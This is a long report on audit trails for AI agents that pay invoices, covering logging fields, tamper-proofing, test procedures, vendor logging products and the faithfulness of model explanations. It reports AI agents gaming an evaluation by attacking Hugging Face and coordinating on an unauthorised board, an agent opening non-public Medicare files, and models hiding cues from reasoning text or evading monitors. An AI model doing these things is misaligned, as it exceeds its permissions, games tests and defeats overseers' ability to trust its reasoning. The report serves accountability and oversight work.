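| Rule | Fields needed from the audit record | Decidable? |
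|---|---|---|
| Pay each invoice only once | Link to the invoice | Yes |
| Pay no more than the invoice amount | Link to the invoice, amount paid | Yes |
| Pay only the supplier's account on file | Link to the invoice, account paid | Yes |
| Release no money before approval | Time of approval | Yes |
| Change nothing after approval | What the clerk saw, amount paid, account paid | Yes |
| Pay no more than the agent proposed | Original proposal, amount paid | Yes |
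| Use only tested versions of the tool | Tool version | Yes |
| Only trained clerks approve payments | Approver's identity | No |
| Nobody approves a payment to an account they entered | Approver's identity, account paid | No |
| A manager approves payments above £10,000 | Approver's identity, amount paid | No |

The three undecidable rules are the ones that protect the company against a dishonest or untrained colleague, and the other seven don't compensate for them. A rule also counts as decidable whether or not the company obeyed it, so a record that proves 40 duplicate payments still gets a perfect score on this measure.

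The missing field can come from another system's records instead of the agent's own log. If the payment system stores the name of whoever clicked "approve", the wholesaler can combine the two records, provided both carry the same reference number for the payment. Without a shared reference number, someone has to match the entries by amount and time, which fails when two payments of £1,500 go out in the same minute.

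The method covers only rules that software could check from recorded facts. A rule such as "Do not pay unreasonable delivery charges" needs a person's judgement even if the record is perfect, and the paper leaves such rules to future research. For now, each company also has to derive its own fields. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that policymakers and standards bodies define "audit profiles" that set out the minimum evidence a record must hold in each sector. An agreed profile for accounts payable would spare every wholesaler from drawing up the same table.

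### Protecting the record from changes

An audit record is weak evidence if the person under suspicion could have edited it. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection:

- At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry without detection. An ordinary database table is usually at this level.
- At level 1, the log is append-only, so that nobody can delete or reorder its entries, but no cryptographic check ties the entries together.
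- At level 2, a hash chain links the entries.
- At level 3, digital signatures also allow an outsider to verify the entries without relying on the system that produced them.

A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a piece of data. Changing one digit of the data produces a different fingerprint, and with a sound method nobody can feasibly construct other data with the same one. In a hash chain, each entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it:

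fingerprint of entry 18 = hash(contents of entry 18 + fingerprint of entry 17)

If someone later changes the amount in entry 17, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 18, and a routine check exposes the change. To hide it, they would have to recompute the fingerprints of entry 17 and every entry after it. An administrator with full control of the log could do that, so the company should regularly copy the latest fingerprint somewhere the administrator cannot reach. The copy also exposes the deletion of entries from the end of the log, which would otherwise leave a shorter chain that still passes the check.

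To sign a log entry, the signer uses a secret key to compute a value from the entry. Anyone with the matching public key can check that value, so the wholesaler's auditors don't have to trust the supplier's software. But if the agent can use the secret key freely, a faulty or manipulated agent can sign false entries. Even a properly made signature proves only that the entry hasn't changed since it was signed, not that the tool recorded the right amount. Signing old logs after a dispute has begun doesn't help much, because nobody can show that they were intact until then.

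The log needs protection from unauthorised reading as well as forgery. A log detailed enough to reconstruct payments contains suppliers' bank details and perhaps sole traders' personal data, which makes it a target for theft and brings it under data-protection law. Nian and colleagues mention redaction, encryption and storing fingerprints in place of full documents as ways to limit the exposure, but they do not establish which of these keeps enough detail for an audit. The wholesaler could store the invoice once, under restricted access, and keep only a link and a fingerprint in the log.

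### The test in six steps

1. List the rules that the tool's actions must obey, including those that staff follow without ever having written them down.
2. Derive the fields that each rule needs, and compare them with the supplier's description of the log.
3. Draw a random sample of actions from the business systems: payments from the bank statement, emails from the mail server, changed bank details from the supplier file.
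4. Stage some difficult cases, such as a rejected proposal that the agent submits again or a payment that times out.
5. Give the list of actions and the audit record to someone who had no part in them, and ask for a reconstruction of each action within a time limit.
6. Compare the answers with the business systems and with the script of the staged cases, then calculate the scores.

The third step is easy to get wrong. If a tester picks 40 entries from the log, all 40 will be in the log, so the action coverage will be 1 even if other actions are missing from it. Only a source independent of the tool can reveal a payment that the tool failed to record. The bank statement covers payments, but it doesn't show when an agent merely reads a file. To check reads, the tester needs the access records of the system that holds the files.

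Staged cases are necessary because the business systems rarely show what happened before an action succeeded. For example, the bank's records show the payment but not the two proposals that a clerk refused. A tester who has written the script knows how many phases occurred, and can use that number as a reliable denominator for phase coverage. If possible, some of the staged cases should run on a day when the supplier updates the tool, because an update can change what the tool logs.

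The outsider in the fifth step should not be able to ask the clerk or the supplier's engineers for help. A colleague from another department or the company's external accountant would be suitable. If this person needs an engineer to explain the entries, the record is inadequate for the wholesaler's purpose, even if every field is present. The tester should also note how long each reconstruction takes and try altering an entry in a test copy of the log to see whether the integrity check detects the change.

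### Scoring forty payments

Suppose the wholesaler draws 40 payments at random from a month's bank statement and finds 38 in the record. It also stages ten payments, each with six phases: reading the invoice, a first proposal, a rejection, a second proposal, an approval and the payment. The log keeps only the successful attempt, so the first proposal and the rejection are missing each time. If those two phases together take five steps per payment, the gap burden is 50 steps across the ten payments. The minimum levels below are also assumptions, like the rest of the case.

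| Measure | Result | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Action coverage | 38 ÷ 40 = 0.95 | 1 |
| Record fidelity | 266 ÷ 304 = 0.875 | 1 |
| Phase coverage (staged payments) | 40 ÷ 60 = 0.67 | 0.9 |
| Gap burden (staged payments) | 50 steps | At most 10 steps |
| Decidable share | 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7 | 1 |
| Attribution completeness | 0 ÷ 40 = 0 | 1 |
| Integrity level | 2 | 2 |

The 38 recorded payments should have eight fields each, or 304 in total. The approver's identity is missing from every one, so 304 − 38 = 266 fields are present. Without the approver's identity, three rules can't be checked and every chain of responsibility breaks at its third link, so the average recovered chain is 38 × 2 ÷ 40 = 1.9 links out of four. A buyer who saw only the score of 266 out of 304 might think the record nearly complete.

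If the supplier added the approver's identity to the log, fidelity and the decidable share would both rise to 1, and attribution completeness would rise from 0 to 0.95. The wholesaler should ask for this first because it is a small change that would help so much, though only with new payments. The missing rejections and the two missing payments are separate faults, and the tool would still fail until the supplier fixed them.

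In a sample of 40 payments, the tester will notice a field that the tool never records as soon as they open the first payment, but rare gaps are harder to measure. If two of the 40 payments are missing from the log, the true share of missing payments could, at 95% confidence, be anywhere between about 0.6% and 17%, or roughly 60 to 1,700 payments a month. Even if none are missing, the true rate could still be about 7%, and showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 payments without a gap. For action coverage, checking every payment is therefore better than sampling. If every payment carries a reference number, a simple script can compare the whole bank statement with the log each night, which leaves people's time for the reconstructions.

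### Evidence that such records are feasible

Nian and colleagues support their proposal with three sets of results, all produced with their own tools. For the period before deployment, they scanned the code of six prominent open-source agent projects and found 617 security problems, 269 of which the scanner rated critical. Almost two thirds involved functions that accept unchecked input from the model. The scan did not cover audit records. Instead, they argue that a project that neglects basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, which is plausible but indirect. Raw scanner counts may also overstate the number of real problems. When the group scanned another open-source assistant, OpenClaw, with a later version of the tool, automatic sorting dismissed 615 of 680 findings as probable false alarms.

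The second set is more useful to a buyer. It concerns Aegis, a layer of software that intercepts each tool call before it takes effect, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person. Aegis also records the full details of the call and the decision in signed, hash-chained entries. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so the added delay is not a good reason to go without a record. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

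At that rate, the wholesaler's 10,000 monthly payments would produce 120 false stops if the agent made one intercepted call per payment. At two minutes a case, a clerk would spend four hours a month clearing them. Five calls per payment would produce 600 false stops, which would take 20 hours to clear. The harmless calls in the experiment were mostly operations such as database queries and file reads, so the rate for payments may well differ. Aegis also captured only part of the chain of responsibility. It recorded which component made the call and in which session, but not everyone who had passed the task along.

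The third set deals with lost logs. The researchers hid statistical signals in the text that each of several cooperating agents generated, so that someone with the right key could later work out which agent wrote each passage. In ordinary conditions, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, it still attributed 21% to 24% to the right agent, while the comparison methods managed about 4% at best. The signals have to be in place before anything goes wrong, and they cannot restore an approval that nobody recorded. A payment instruction is mostly numbers, so it would probably offer little text to carry the signals.

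Nobody has yet shown the whole procedure, from recorded action to verdict, working on a single deployed system, and the paper did not examine commercial products. The measures are a well-argued guide to what to ask about a record, but there is no proof that tools with higher scores lead to better investigations.

Even in a good record, the fault can be hard to find. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark of logs from failed runs by groups of agents, on which the best of three early automatic methods identified the step responsible in only 14.2% of cases. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) point out in *LEDGER* that people reviewing a display of every event still have to work out which ones matter for a particular conclusion. Their software, demonstrated on examples from coding and data analysis, arranges the events of a session into a graph that connects each conclusion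 to the actions and checks behind it. Until such aids have a track record, the timed reconstruction by an outsider is the best available indication of how usable a record is.

### Activity without content in Microsoft's logs

Companies can build agents with Microsoft's Copilot Studio and search the records of their activity in its Purview portal. According to Microsoft, the audit log for a conversation between a user and an agent contains the date and time, identifiers for the user and the resources involved, and the transcript number, but not the text. Microsoft keeps the text separately, and a second tool in Purview attempts to retrieve it. Some channels are not logged at all.

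The two parts of the record can be kept for different lengths of time, because Microsoft lets companies set retention policies for prompts and responses. An administrator who wants to limit stored personal data can set the retention period for the text to zero days. The company would then have a full list of conversations but no way to learn what anyone had asked for, which the test would class as high action coverage and low record fidelity.

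These logs are otherwise detailed. Microsoft's list of properties includes each file or email that the tool read, created or changed, whether the attempt succeeded, and the versions of the agent and the model. That would be enough to find every document a faulty version had touched. The list has no field for a person's approval, so a company would have to get that record from its payment system. Microsoft says its sign-in records now also show whether an agent performed an action, which helps to separate the agent's work from that of the employee whose permissions it uses. An agent's sign-ins may be spread over four types of log, so an investigator has to search all four.

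Retention is a more serious gap for the wholesaler. Microsoft keeps audit logs for AI applications from other companies for 180 days and charges for them by the number of records. The wholesaler needs 16 months, and 180 days is also a few days short of the AI Act's six-month minimum for high-risk systems. Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* gives 365 days as the limit for administrators' activities under a higher-priced licence. The wholesaler would need to export the records regularly or negotiate a longer period in the contract.

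Microsoft's descriptions of what auditing captures don't fully agree, but they cover different products, so they could both be right. According to Microsoft's training material, auditing records that an exchange took place but not the prompt or the response, and readers are referred to eDiscovery, a tool for collecting evidence for legal cases. On its page about Agent 365, a service for managing agents, Microsoft states that the audit log captures prompts and responses. For Agent 365, auditing also covers what an agent does with tools and other agents, whereas eDiscovery covers only its exchanges with people. When an agent pays an invoice, an auditor most needs to read its exchange with the payment tool.

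A buyer can answer such questions faster by testing the tool than by reading about it. A test reported on Topedia found that the log recorded administrative changes to agents built in Copilot Studio, but not to Microsoft's prebuilt agents or agents from other suppliers. One wrongly deployed agent was impossible to trace. Microsoft may have fixed this since, which is another reason to repeat the test after updates.

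### Records that stop at the edge of a system

An agent that pays invoices has to connect to the accounting software, the supplier file and the bank. Many agents make such connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for linking agents to data and tools. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software kits, so a buyer is likely to encounter it. If the agent and the accounting software keep separate logs, an auditor needs a way to match their entries.

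In *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* (IAPP, September 2026), Duraphe argues that MCP lacks built-in standards for tracing and logging. He says the latest release lets a company decide centrally which agents may connect to which systems. Those controls determine what an agent is allowed to do, but a company investigating an incident also needs to know what the agent did.

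His criticism needs some qualification, because the July specification of the Model Context Protocol (2026) sets the names of the fields that carry a trace identifier from one system to the next. An auditor can therefore follow a request from the agent through the connecting software to whatever that software calls, as long as every system along the way stores the identifier and passes it on. The specification also marks the protocol's own logging function as outdated and directs developers to OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for collecting such traces. The old function will keep working for at least twelve months, but new products should not adopt it.

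A shared identifier links log entries across systems, but it doesn't ensure that the systems record who approved a request or prevent later changes to the log. The new release also removes the protocol's session number, which earlier versions attached to every request in a session. A company that used this number to group an agent's actions now has to use trace identifiers or its own reference.

*The Official MCP 2026 Roadmap Names the Enterprise Gaps* (Dumbris, 2026) reports that the protocol's March plan listed audit trails among four gaps for business users, to be addressed in optional extensions. Two products could then both truthfully claim to support MCP even if only one had the audit extension. The updated August plan prioritises agent identity and enterprise-ready security, according to API Evangelist's *The MCP Roadmap Is An API Roadmap* (2026). For now, the wholesaler should take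 "supports MCP" to describe how a product connects, not whether it keeps an audit trail, and should test at least one payment through every system from the invoice to the bank.

### How long a violation goes unnoticed

Detection latency, as Nian and colleagues define it, ends when the record contains enough evidence to establish the violation. The company usually detects the violation later, because somebody has to read the record. The wholesaler should measure both delays. If a payment to a wrong account appears in the log within a second but nobody reads the log until Friday, the wholesaler needs an automatic alert rather than a better log.

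Sophisticated companies have this problem too. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's agents opened non-public files of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, and OpenAI learned of this only after a delay. Opening a file can stay hidden for a long time because the file looks the same afterwards, whereas a duplicate payment disturbs the accounts and the recipient of a misdirected email may complain. The access record may be the only sign of such an action, and it shortens the delay only if someone or something checks it.

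A month later, the first warning came from outside OpenAI. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably been responsible.

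On the earlier assumptions, errors cost the wholesaler £3,000 for every working day they go unnoticed. Alerts on the handful of rules that software can check immediately, such as the rule against paying an invoice twice, cost little by comparison. Breaches of rules that need a person's judgement will always take longer to find, and the wholesaler has to decide how often someone checks a sample of the actions those rules cover.

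### An investigation after the fact

The Hugging Face incident also led to an unusually public reconstruction. On 26 August, about six weeks after the attack, OpenAI published its account together with reports from outside organisations. One of them, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

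These findings closely match the conditions of the test. The messages are recovered actions. The agents were supposed to be isolated, which supplies both the context and the rule they broke, and the figure of 700 separates the agents that took part from those that did not. An outside organisation could establish all this weeks later only because enough evidence had survived. If OpenAI had kept only the agents' final answers, the investigators could not have counted the messages or identified which agents had sent them.

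METR was more cautious about why the agents did it. It thought the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the evaluation's scoring worked, and less at stealing the answers. A second investigator could count the messages again from the same files, but would have to infer the motive, partly from what the agents wrote about their own reasoning. Two careful investigators could read the same passage differently.

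## Whether the model's own explanations count as audit evidence

An accounts department, like the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, may have to rely partly on an agent's own words to learn why it acted. Suppose the wholesaler's agent proposes to pay a £1,500 invoice, and the approval window gives the reason as "matches the order". The model may have written that sentence to explain its decision after making it, or the sentence may come from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models produce before they answer. The window may instead just cite a document, such as purchase order 2207.

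An after-the-fact explanation shows what the tool told the clerk, which matters if the clerk relied on it, but it doesn't show why the model proposed the payment. Reasoning text is better evidence of that, because the model produced it while working out the answer and may have needed it to do so, but it can still omit something that influenced the result. If the model cites an order, the auditor can check it without relying on the model. The order can prove that the model's claim is true, but not that the claim affected the decision.

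Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. An unfaithful explanation can still be correct. For example, an agent may justify a proposed payment by saying that the invoice matches the order. That may be true even if the agent proposed the payment only because the company pays that supplier every month.

### Explanations written after the decision

A faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a test. They gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and collected an answer and an explanation for each. Other models then predicted the answer for a similar patient, first without seeing the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation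 delivered:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions were right 80% of the time without explanations and 85% with them, the score would be 0.05 ÷ 0.20 = 25%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations carried information. These explanations were also more useful than those that other models, even stronger ones, wrote for the same answers.

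However, 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the next case wrong after reading them. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a vehicle should continue straight and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

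A supplier's evidence that its model's explanations are faithful on one task may not carry over to invoices, since *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the task. Asking for an explanation can also make a model's answers worse, according to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026). If the wholesaler wants explanations in daily use, it should measure the agent's error rate with them switched on.

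### Experiments with planted hints

To test whether reasoning text reveals what drove an answer, researchers need cases where they already know the cause, which they can create by planting a hint. Young (2026) describes in *Lie to Me* how Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025 with six kinds of hints in multiple-choice questions, including one that named the answer an expert supposedly favoured. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning text mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Texts that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a reviewer can't assume that a long text is complete.

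Both models are now old. Young used the same six kinds of hints on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each kind of hint. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the wrong answer that the hint suggested. The worst model's reasoning text acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of its cases, and the best model's did so in 89.9%. Model size explained little of the difference.

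The kind of hint mattered more. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own previous answer. An invoice agent that can see last month's approvals might likewise be influenced by them without mentioning it, though the experiment did not cover such work.

These percentages also depend on the method. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice the earlier one. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, he counted acknowledgements more generously, and the model behind the same name may have changed. Classifying the same outputs a second way raised the average across all 12 models from 69.7% to 82.6%. The experiments are good evidence that omissions are common, but a buyer can't use their percentages as the error rate for a particular tool.

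Young also compared the reasoning text with the final answer, the part a clerk normally sees. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in the reasoning text about 87.5% of the time and in the final answer about 28.6% of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero.

### Newer models and restricted access

In some of the most capable models, reasoning text has become less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its reasoning text and is less likely to include incriminating information there. OpenAI adds that its evidence of Astra evading monitors comes largely from tests in which the model was instructed to do so. It also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions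 overall.

Ordinary conditions should matter more to an accounts office, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers them separately. A second model tried to work out what Astra had done from its reasoning text, from its actions and final answers, or from all of these together. With the reasoning text alone, the second model did worse on Astra than on Sol at most text lengths. Astra's reasoning texts were shorter, often left out the evidence the second model needed, and were more often empty or nearly empty. Most of the gap closed when Astra wrote more. In one set of health questions, though, a planted cue shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning text contained what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". With only actions and final answers, the second model did better on Astra than on Sol, partly because Astra's final answers in two of the tests cited the planted cue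 more often.

Other developers report similar problems. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models, and that Google DeepMind finds its new Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than past models, although its text remains legible. Davies and Bearman describe three ways in which reasoning text can mislead. The model may settle on an answer and then write reasons for it. It may need the text for its computation even though the words don't describe that computation. Or it may hide its real reasoning in its choice of words, though OpenAI has not seen Astra do this. Detecting each one requires a different test.

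Many buyers never see the full text of a model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* explains that users get only summaries of the reasoning of models such as o3. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes the same arrangement for its Claude 4 models, and a later Anthropic support page describes reasoning that reaches customers' software as encrypted blocks. Davies and Bearman want developers to give the raw text to qualified third parties, such as governments and accredited researchers, but a wholesaler is unlikely to qualify. The "reasoning" field in the wholesaler's log may therefore contain a summary of a text that was itself incomplete, so the wholesaler should ask the supplier exactly what the field holds.

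### The case for keeping reasoning text

The planted hints may make reasoning text look less reliable than it is. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) points out that a model can use a simple hint without writing anything down. METR therefore also tested harder hints, some of which the models could use only by working through them in text. In 21,272 such runs, it found three in which the text plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the hint.

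METR also had another model read the text and the answer, without the clue, and judge whether the first model had used one. This second model caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly judged that 96.2% of the other runs hadn't. It did about as well on clues so simple that the models didn't need the text. But METR had to use an unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues reliably, and tested models much older than Astra.

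Reasoning text can also be useful when it is wrong about where an idea came from. In an illustration by METR, the hint is "7 + 8 × 2", and the text attributes the numbers to a dream but shows every step to 23, so the reader can still follow the calculation. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) likewise argues that reasoning text can be faithful without mentioning the hint. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) found that the reasoning texts of several leading models were easy to follow and contained most of the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. They present their measure as a complement to tests with deliberately evasive models.

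By the same logic, the text should be most informative to the wholesaler about work that takes several steps, such as reconciling a 60-line invoice with two partial deliveries, and least informative about shortcuts, such as trusting a familiar supplier. An investigator can use it as a lead. For instance, an investigator who finds a mention of a delivery note that isn't in the file has reason to call the warehouse. But a text with nothing suspicious in it is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

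### Checking "it matches the order"

An auditor can test the agent's stated reason without assuming it is true. Suppose, again using assumed figures, that the £1,500 invoice is for 100 cartons at £15 each.

**Comparing the source with the claim.** The auditor opens purchase order 2207 as it stood when the agent made its proposal. It lists 100 cartons at £15 from the same supplier, so the claim is true. The auditor then checks the access record to see when the agent opened the order. If the agent opened it only after making the proposal, the order can't have been the reason for the proposal.

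An auditor can recompute the payment using the wholesaler's fixed rule, which is to pay for the quantity ordered or received, whichever is lower, at the price on the order. The delivery note shows that only 80 cartons arrived, so the correct payment is 80 × £15 = £1,200. The agent's proposal is £300 too high, even though the invoice matches the order. Since ordinary software can apply this rule to every invoice, the wholesaler could run the check before each payment instead of waiting for an audit.

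The auditor reruns the case with one fact changed at a time, using a test copy of the agent that has no access to the bank. In 20 runs of the original case, the agent proposes paying the full £1,500 every time. When the auditor changes the order to 60 cartons and £900, the agent still proposes £1,500 in 18 of 20 runs, so the order evidently has little influence. The auditor then restores the order and replaces the supplier's name on all the documents with that of a company the wholesaler has never paid. The agent now proposes the payment in only 3 of 20 runs. It seems to rely on the supplier being familiar, so it would probably also pass a familiar supplier's invoice that didn't match the order.

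The altered documents have to be believable. Mayne and colleagues criticise earlier tests for edits that produced incoherent cases. If the auditor changed the number of cartons but left the order's total at £1,500, the agent might react to the contradiction. They also criticise the tests for changing only one thing at a time, which misses combinations. An agent that accepts an invoice when either the order or the delivery note agrees with it would show no effect until the auditor changed both.

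Repetition is necessary because one changed answer could be due to chance. METR used only mathematics questions that a model had failed in all ten attempts, since a model that fails once may succeed the second time without any clue. Even 20 reruns show only how the agent tends to behave in such cases and can't prove what caused the original proposal.

### Why a rerun may not reproduce the decision

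A language model usually picks each next piece of text at random from weighted options, so the same invoice can lead to different proposals. *From Plausible to Actionable* notes that explanations can also vary between runs. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Young set it to zero and also fixed the seed, the number from which the random choices start, where the provider supported it. These settings reduce the variation, but a model running on a provider's servers may still produce different outputs from the same input.

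The supplier may also have updated the model without changing its name, as Young suspected with DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI warns in its system card that the comparison figures for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch.

The documents can change as well. Suppose someone corrects order 2207 from 100 cartons to 80 the day after the payment. A rerun would compare the invoice with the corrected order and might reject the invoice, so the auditor could wrongly conclude that the agent had missed a mismatch. To prevent such mistakes, the wholesaler needs to store the following for each decision, in addition to the fields its rules require.

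| What to store | Why |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and provider | One name can cover several versions |
| Version of the agent's standing instructions and software tools | These can change while the model stays the same |
| Temperature, seed and reasoning settings, including defaults | They affect the answer and how much reasoning the model does |
| Complete input, in the order the model received it | A rerun needs the same starting point |
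| Each source document as the agent read it | Someone may correct or delete the original |
| Replies from other systems, such as a check of bank details | The same query may return something else later |
| Output, explanation and any reasoning text, marked as full or summarised | An auditor needs the original wording and has to know what it is |
| Version of the fixed rule | The auditor should apply the rule in force at the time |

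A fingerprint can't restore a document's earlier text, so the wholesaler has to keep a copy as well. Defaults belong in the record because a blank setting can mean different things for different models, as Anthropic's current documentation shows for its reasoning settings.

The supplier's software can also interfere with a rerun. For some accounts and models, Anthropic's service returns an error if a customer alters the instructions, tools or messages that came before a block of encrypted reasoning. The customer can remove the block, but the model then continues without its earlier reasoning. An auditor who wants to change one fact in a long run should therefore restart it from the beginning.

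Once the supplier withdraws a model version, nobody outside the supplier can rerun it, however complete the wholesaler's record is. The wholesaler should therefore run its changed-fact tests on important kinds of invoice while the version is still in service. It can plan these tests only if the supplier is required to announce changes in advance.

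## Securing records and audit rights from the supplier

Several protections, including advance notice of model changes, can come only from the supplier. Suppose the wholesaler buys the invoice agent from a small software company. That company sends each invoice to a model developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, whose model runs in a cloud provider's data centre. All three may hold part of the record, but the wholesaler has a contract only with the software company.

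The wholesaler can see the invoices it sends and the proposals that come back, but not the instructions the software company adds to each invoice. It learns which model version produced a proposal only if the tool reports it. It can't tell whether anyone at the three companies has read its invoices, or whether their logs are complete.

### Three months of missing log entries

Even a large supplier can lose log entries without noticing. In November 2025, OpenAI's API platform, which companies use to build products on its models, stopped recording some administrative events. According to OpenAI, its engineers had split a large service into smaller ones and failed to set a value that one of them needed to publish audit events. A separate fault had disrupted the monitoring, and OpenAI had no alarm for a drop in the number of events. It learned of the problem on 19 February 2026, when customers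 reported it.

OpenAI fixed the fault within two and a half hours but couldn't recover everything. The missing events included the creation and deletion of access keys and the addition of users. OpenAI began rebuilding what entries it could from other data, but it had permanently lost the "actor" field, which identifies the user or key behind a change and the internet address it came from. For some event types, it could recover only the latest change to each item. If someone had created an unauthorised key in December, the rebuilt log might show the key but not who created it.

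OpenAI has since added alarms for unexpected drops in each type of event. It also suggested that affected customers consult their own identity and change-management logs. The wholesaler needs its own similar alarm, because the supplier can't warn it about missing records that the supplier hasn't noticed.

### Terms to settle before purchase

PYMNTS reports that companies now ask AI vendors for more transparency about retention periods, deletion rights, auditability and portability. The table shows such requests as contract terms for the invented wholesaler. The periods are assumptions, and a lawyer would have to draft the wording.

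| Subject | What the wholesaler asks for | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Export | All the fields its rules need, every night, in a format that ordinary software can read | Staff can view entries on a dashboard but can't compare them with the bank statement |
| Retention | 16 months, or enough time to export everything before deletion | The log expires before the auditors ask about a payment |
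| Incidents | Original records within 24 hours, an engineer to explain them, and an immediate halt to deletion | Routine deletion destroys the evidence while the parties argue |
| Changes | 30 days' notice of a new model version, new instructions or a new log format | Nobody can rerun old cases or read new entries |
| Testing | Permission to plant seeded errors, alter test documents and bring in an outside auditor | The supplier treats the tests as misuse and suspends the account |
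| Subcontractors | A list of every company that holds prompts or logs, and matching duties for each | The software company promises records that only the model developer had |
| End of contract | A final export with an explanation of the fields, 90 days of read access, then written confirmation of deletion | The wholesaler loses its evidence along with its login |

The terms on incidents and subcontractors depend on each other. Suppose the agent pays a fraudster on 1 March, and the real supplier complains on 15 April that it hasn't been paid. If the model developer deletes its data after 30 days, its copy was gone two weeks before the complaint. An order to halt deletion would come too late, so the software company has to keep its own copy from the start.

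The supplier should give notice of changes to the log as well as to the model. On 5 March 2026, OpenAI released a new system for conversation logs, and on 5 June it removed the old export route. A customer that missed the announcement could have found in June that its export no longer worked. The notice period also needs an exception for urgent security fixes, when the supplier could tell the wholesaler the same day and record the new version number with each payment.

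A wholesaler is unlikely to persuade OpenAI or Anthropic to rewrite their standard terms. It has more influence over the small software company, which can choose a model developer whose terms allow it to keep these promises. If the software company refuses, the wholesaler may still be able to record the agent's calls to its own accounting and bank systems, which would show what the agent did but not which instructions it had received.

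### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft offer

All three companies sell business products with audit logs, mainly to help organisations supervise their own staff's use of AI. The table compares them as of late 2026.

| | OpenAI Compliance Platform | Anthropic Compliance API | Microsoft Purview, for Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main coverage | ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Claude Enterprise, plus a feed of events for API customers | Microsoft's assistants and agents built in Copilot Studio |
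| Text of prompts and answers | Yes | Yes for Claude Enterprise | Outside the audit log, through other Purview tools |
| Retention by the supplier | 30 days for logs | Six years for events; other periods for text | 180 days by default for interactions |
| Notable exclusions | API platform, which has separate logs | Text sent through the API with a key; reasoning text | Device identity; Teams activity when transcripts are off |

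The ChatGPT logs are append-only. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* says that customers who want to keep logs for more than 30 days should download them continuously. If the wholesaler's download failed on 1 May and nobody noticed until 10 June, it would have permanently lost about ten days of logs. According to Elastic, which sells software for searching such records, the logs for agents that a company builds in its ChatGPT workspace include runs, memory access and calls to connected systems.

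Anthropic keeps its feed of events, such as a user creating a chat, for six years. Recording starts only when the customer first switches on the Compliance API, and Anthropic does not fill in most earlier events, so a buyer should switch it on before the first employee logs in. Anthropic keeps chats for as long as the customer's retention setting specifies, unless a user deletes them sooner. Transcripts of agent sessions on employees' computers are kept for six years by default, while transcripts of cloud sessions have no default retention period.

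Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* lists what the Compliance API leaves out. The most important exclusion for the wholesaler is the text of prompts and answers that software exchanges through the API with a key. A small software company would probably build its invoice agent this way, so it would have to save the text itself, because neither it nor the wholesaler could retrieve it later. Session transcripts also omit reasoning text and the definitions of the agent's tools, and those from employees' computers omit the standing instructions too.

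Anthropic's exports come without a total count or checksum to prove that they are complete. Anthropic instead advises customers to log each export's start and end points, record count and time, and to store a fingerprint of every record. It also recommends rechecking earlier periods, because an event that enters the feed late can fall outside the window already collected. Repeated downloads can contain the same event twice, so customers have to remove duplicates before counting.

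Anthropic offers a separate log of its own staff's access to customer data. According to Anthropic's *Access Transparency*, this log does not cover Claude Enterprise or models used through Amazon Bedrock. A company may therefore be able to retrieve its employees' chats from Claude Enterprise but not to see whether Anthropic's staff have read them.

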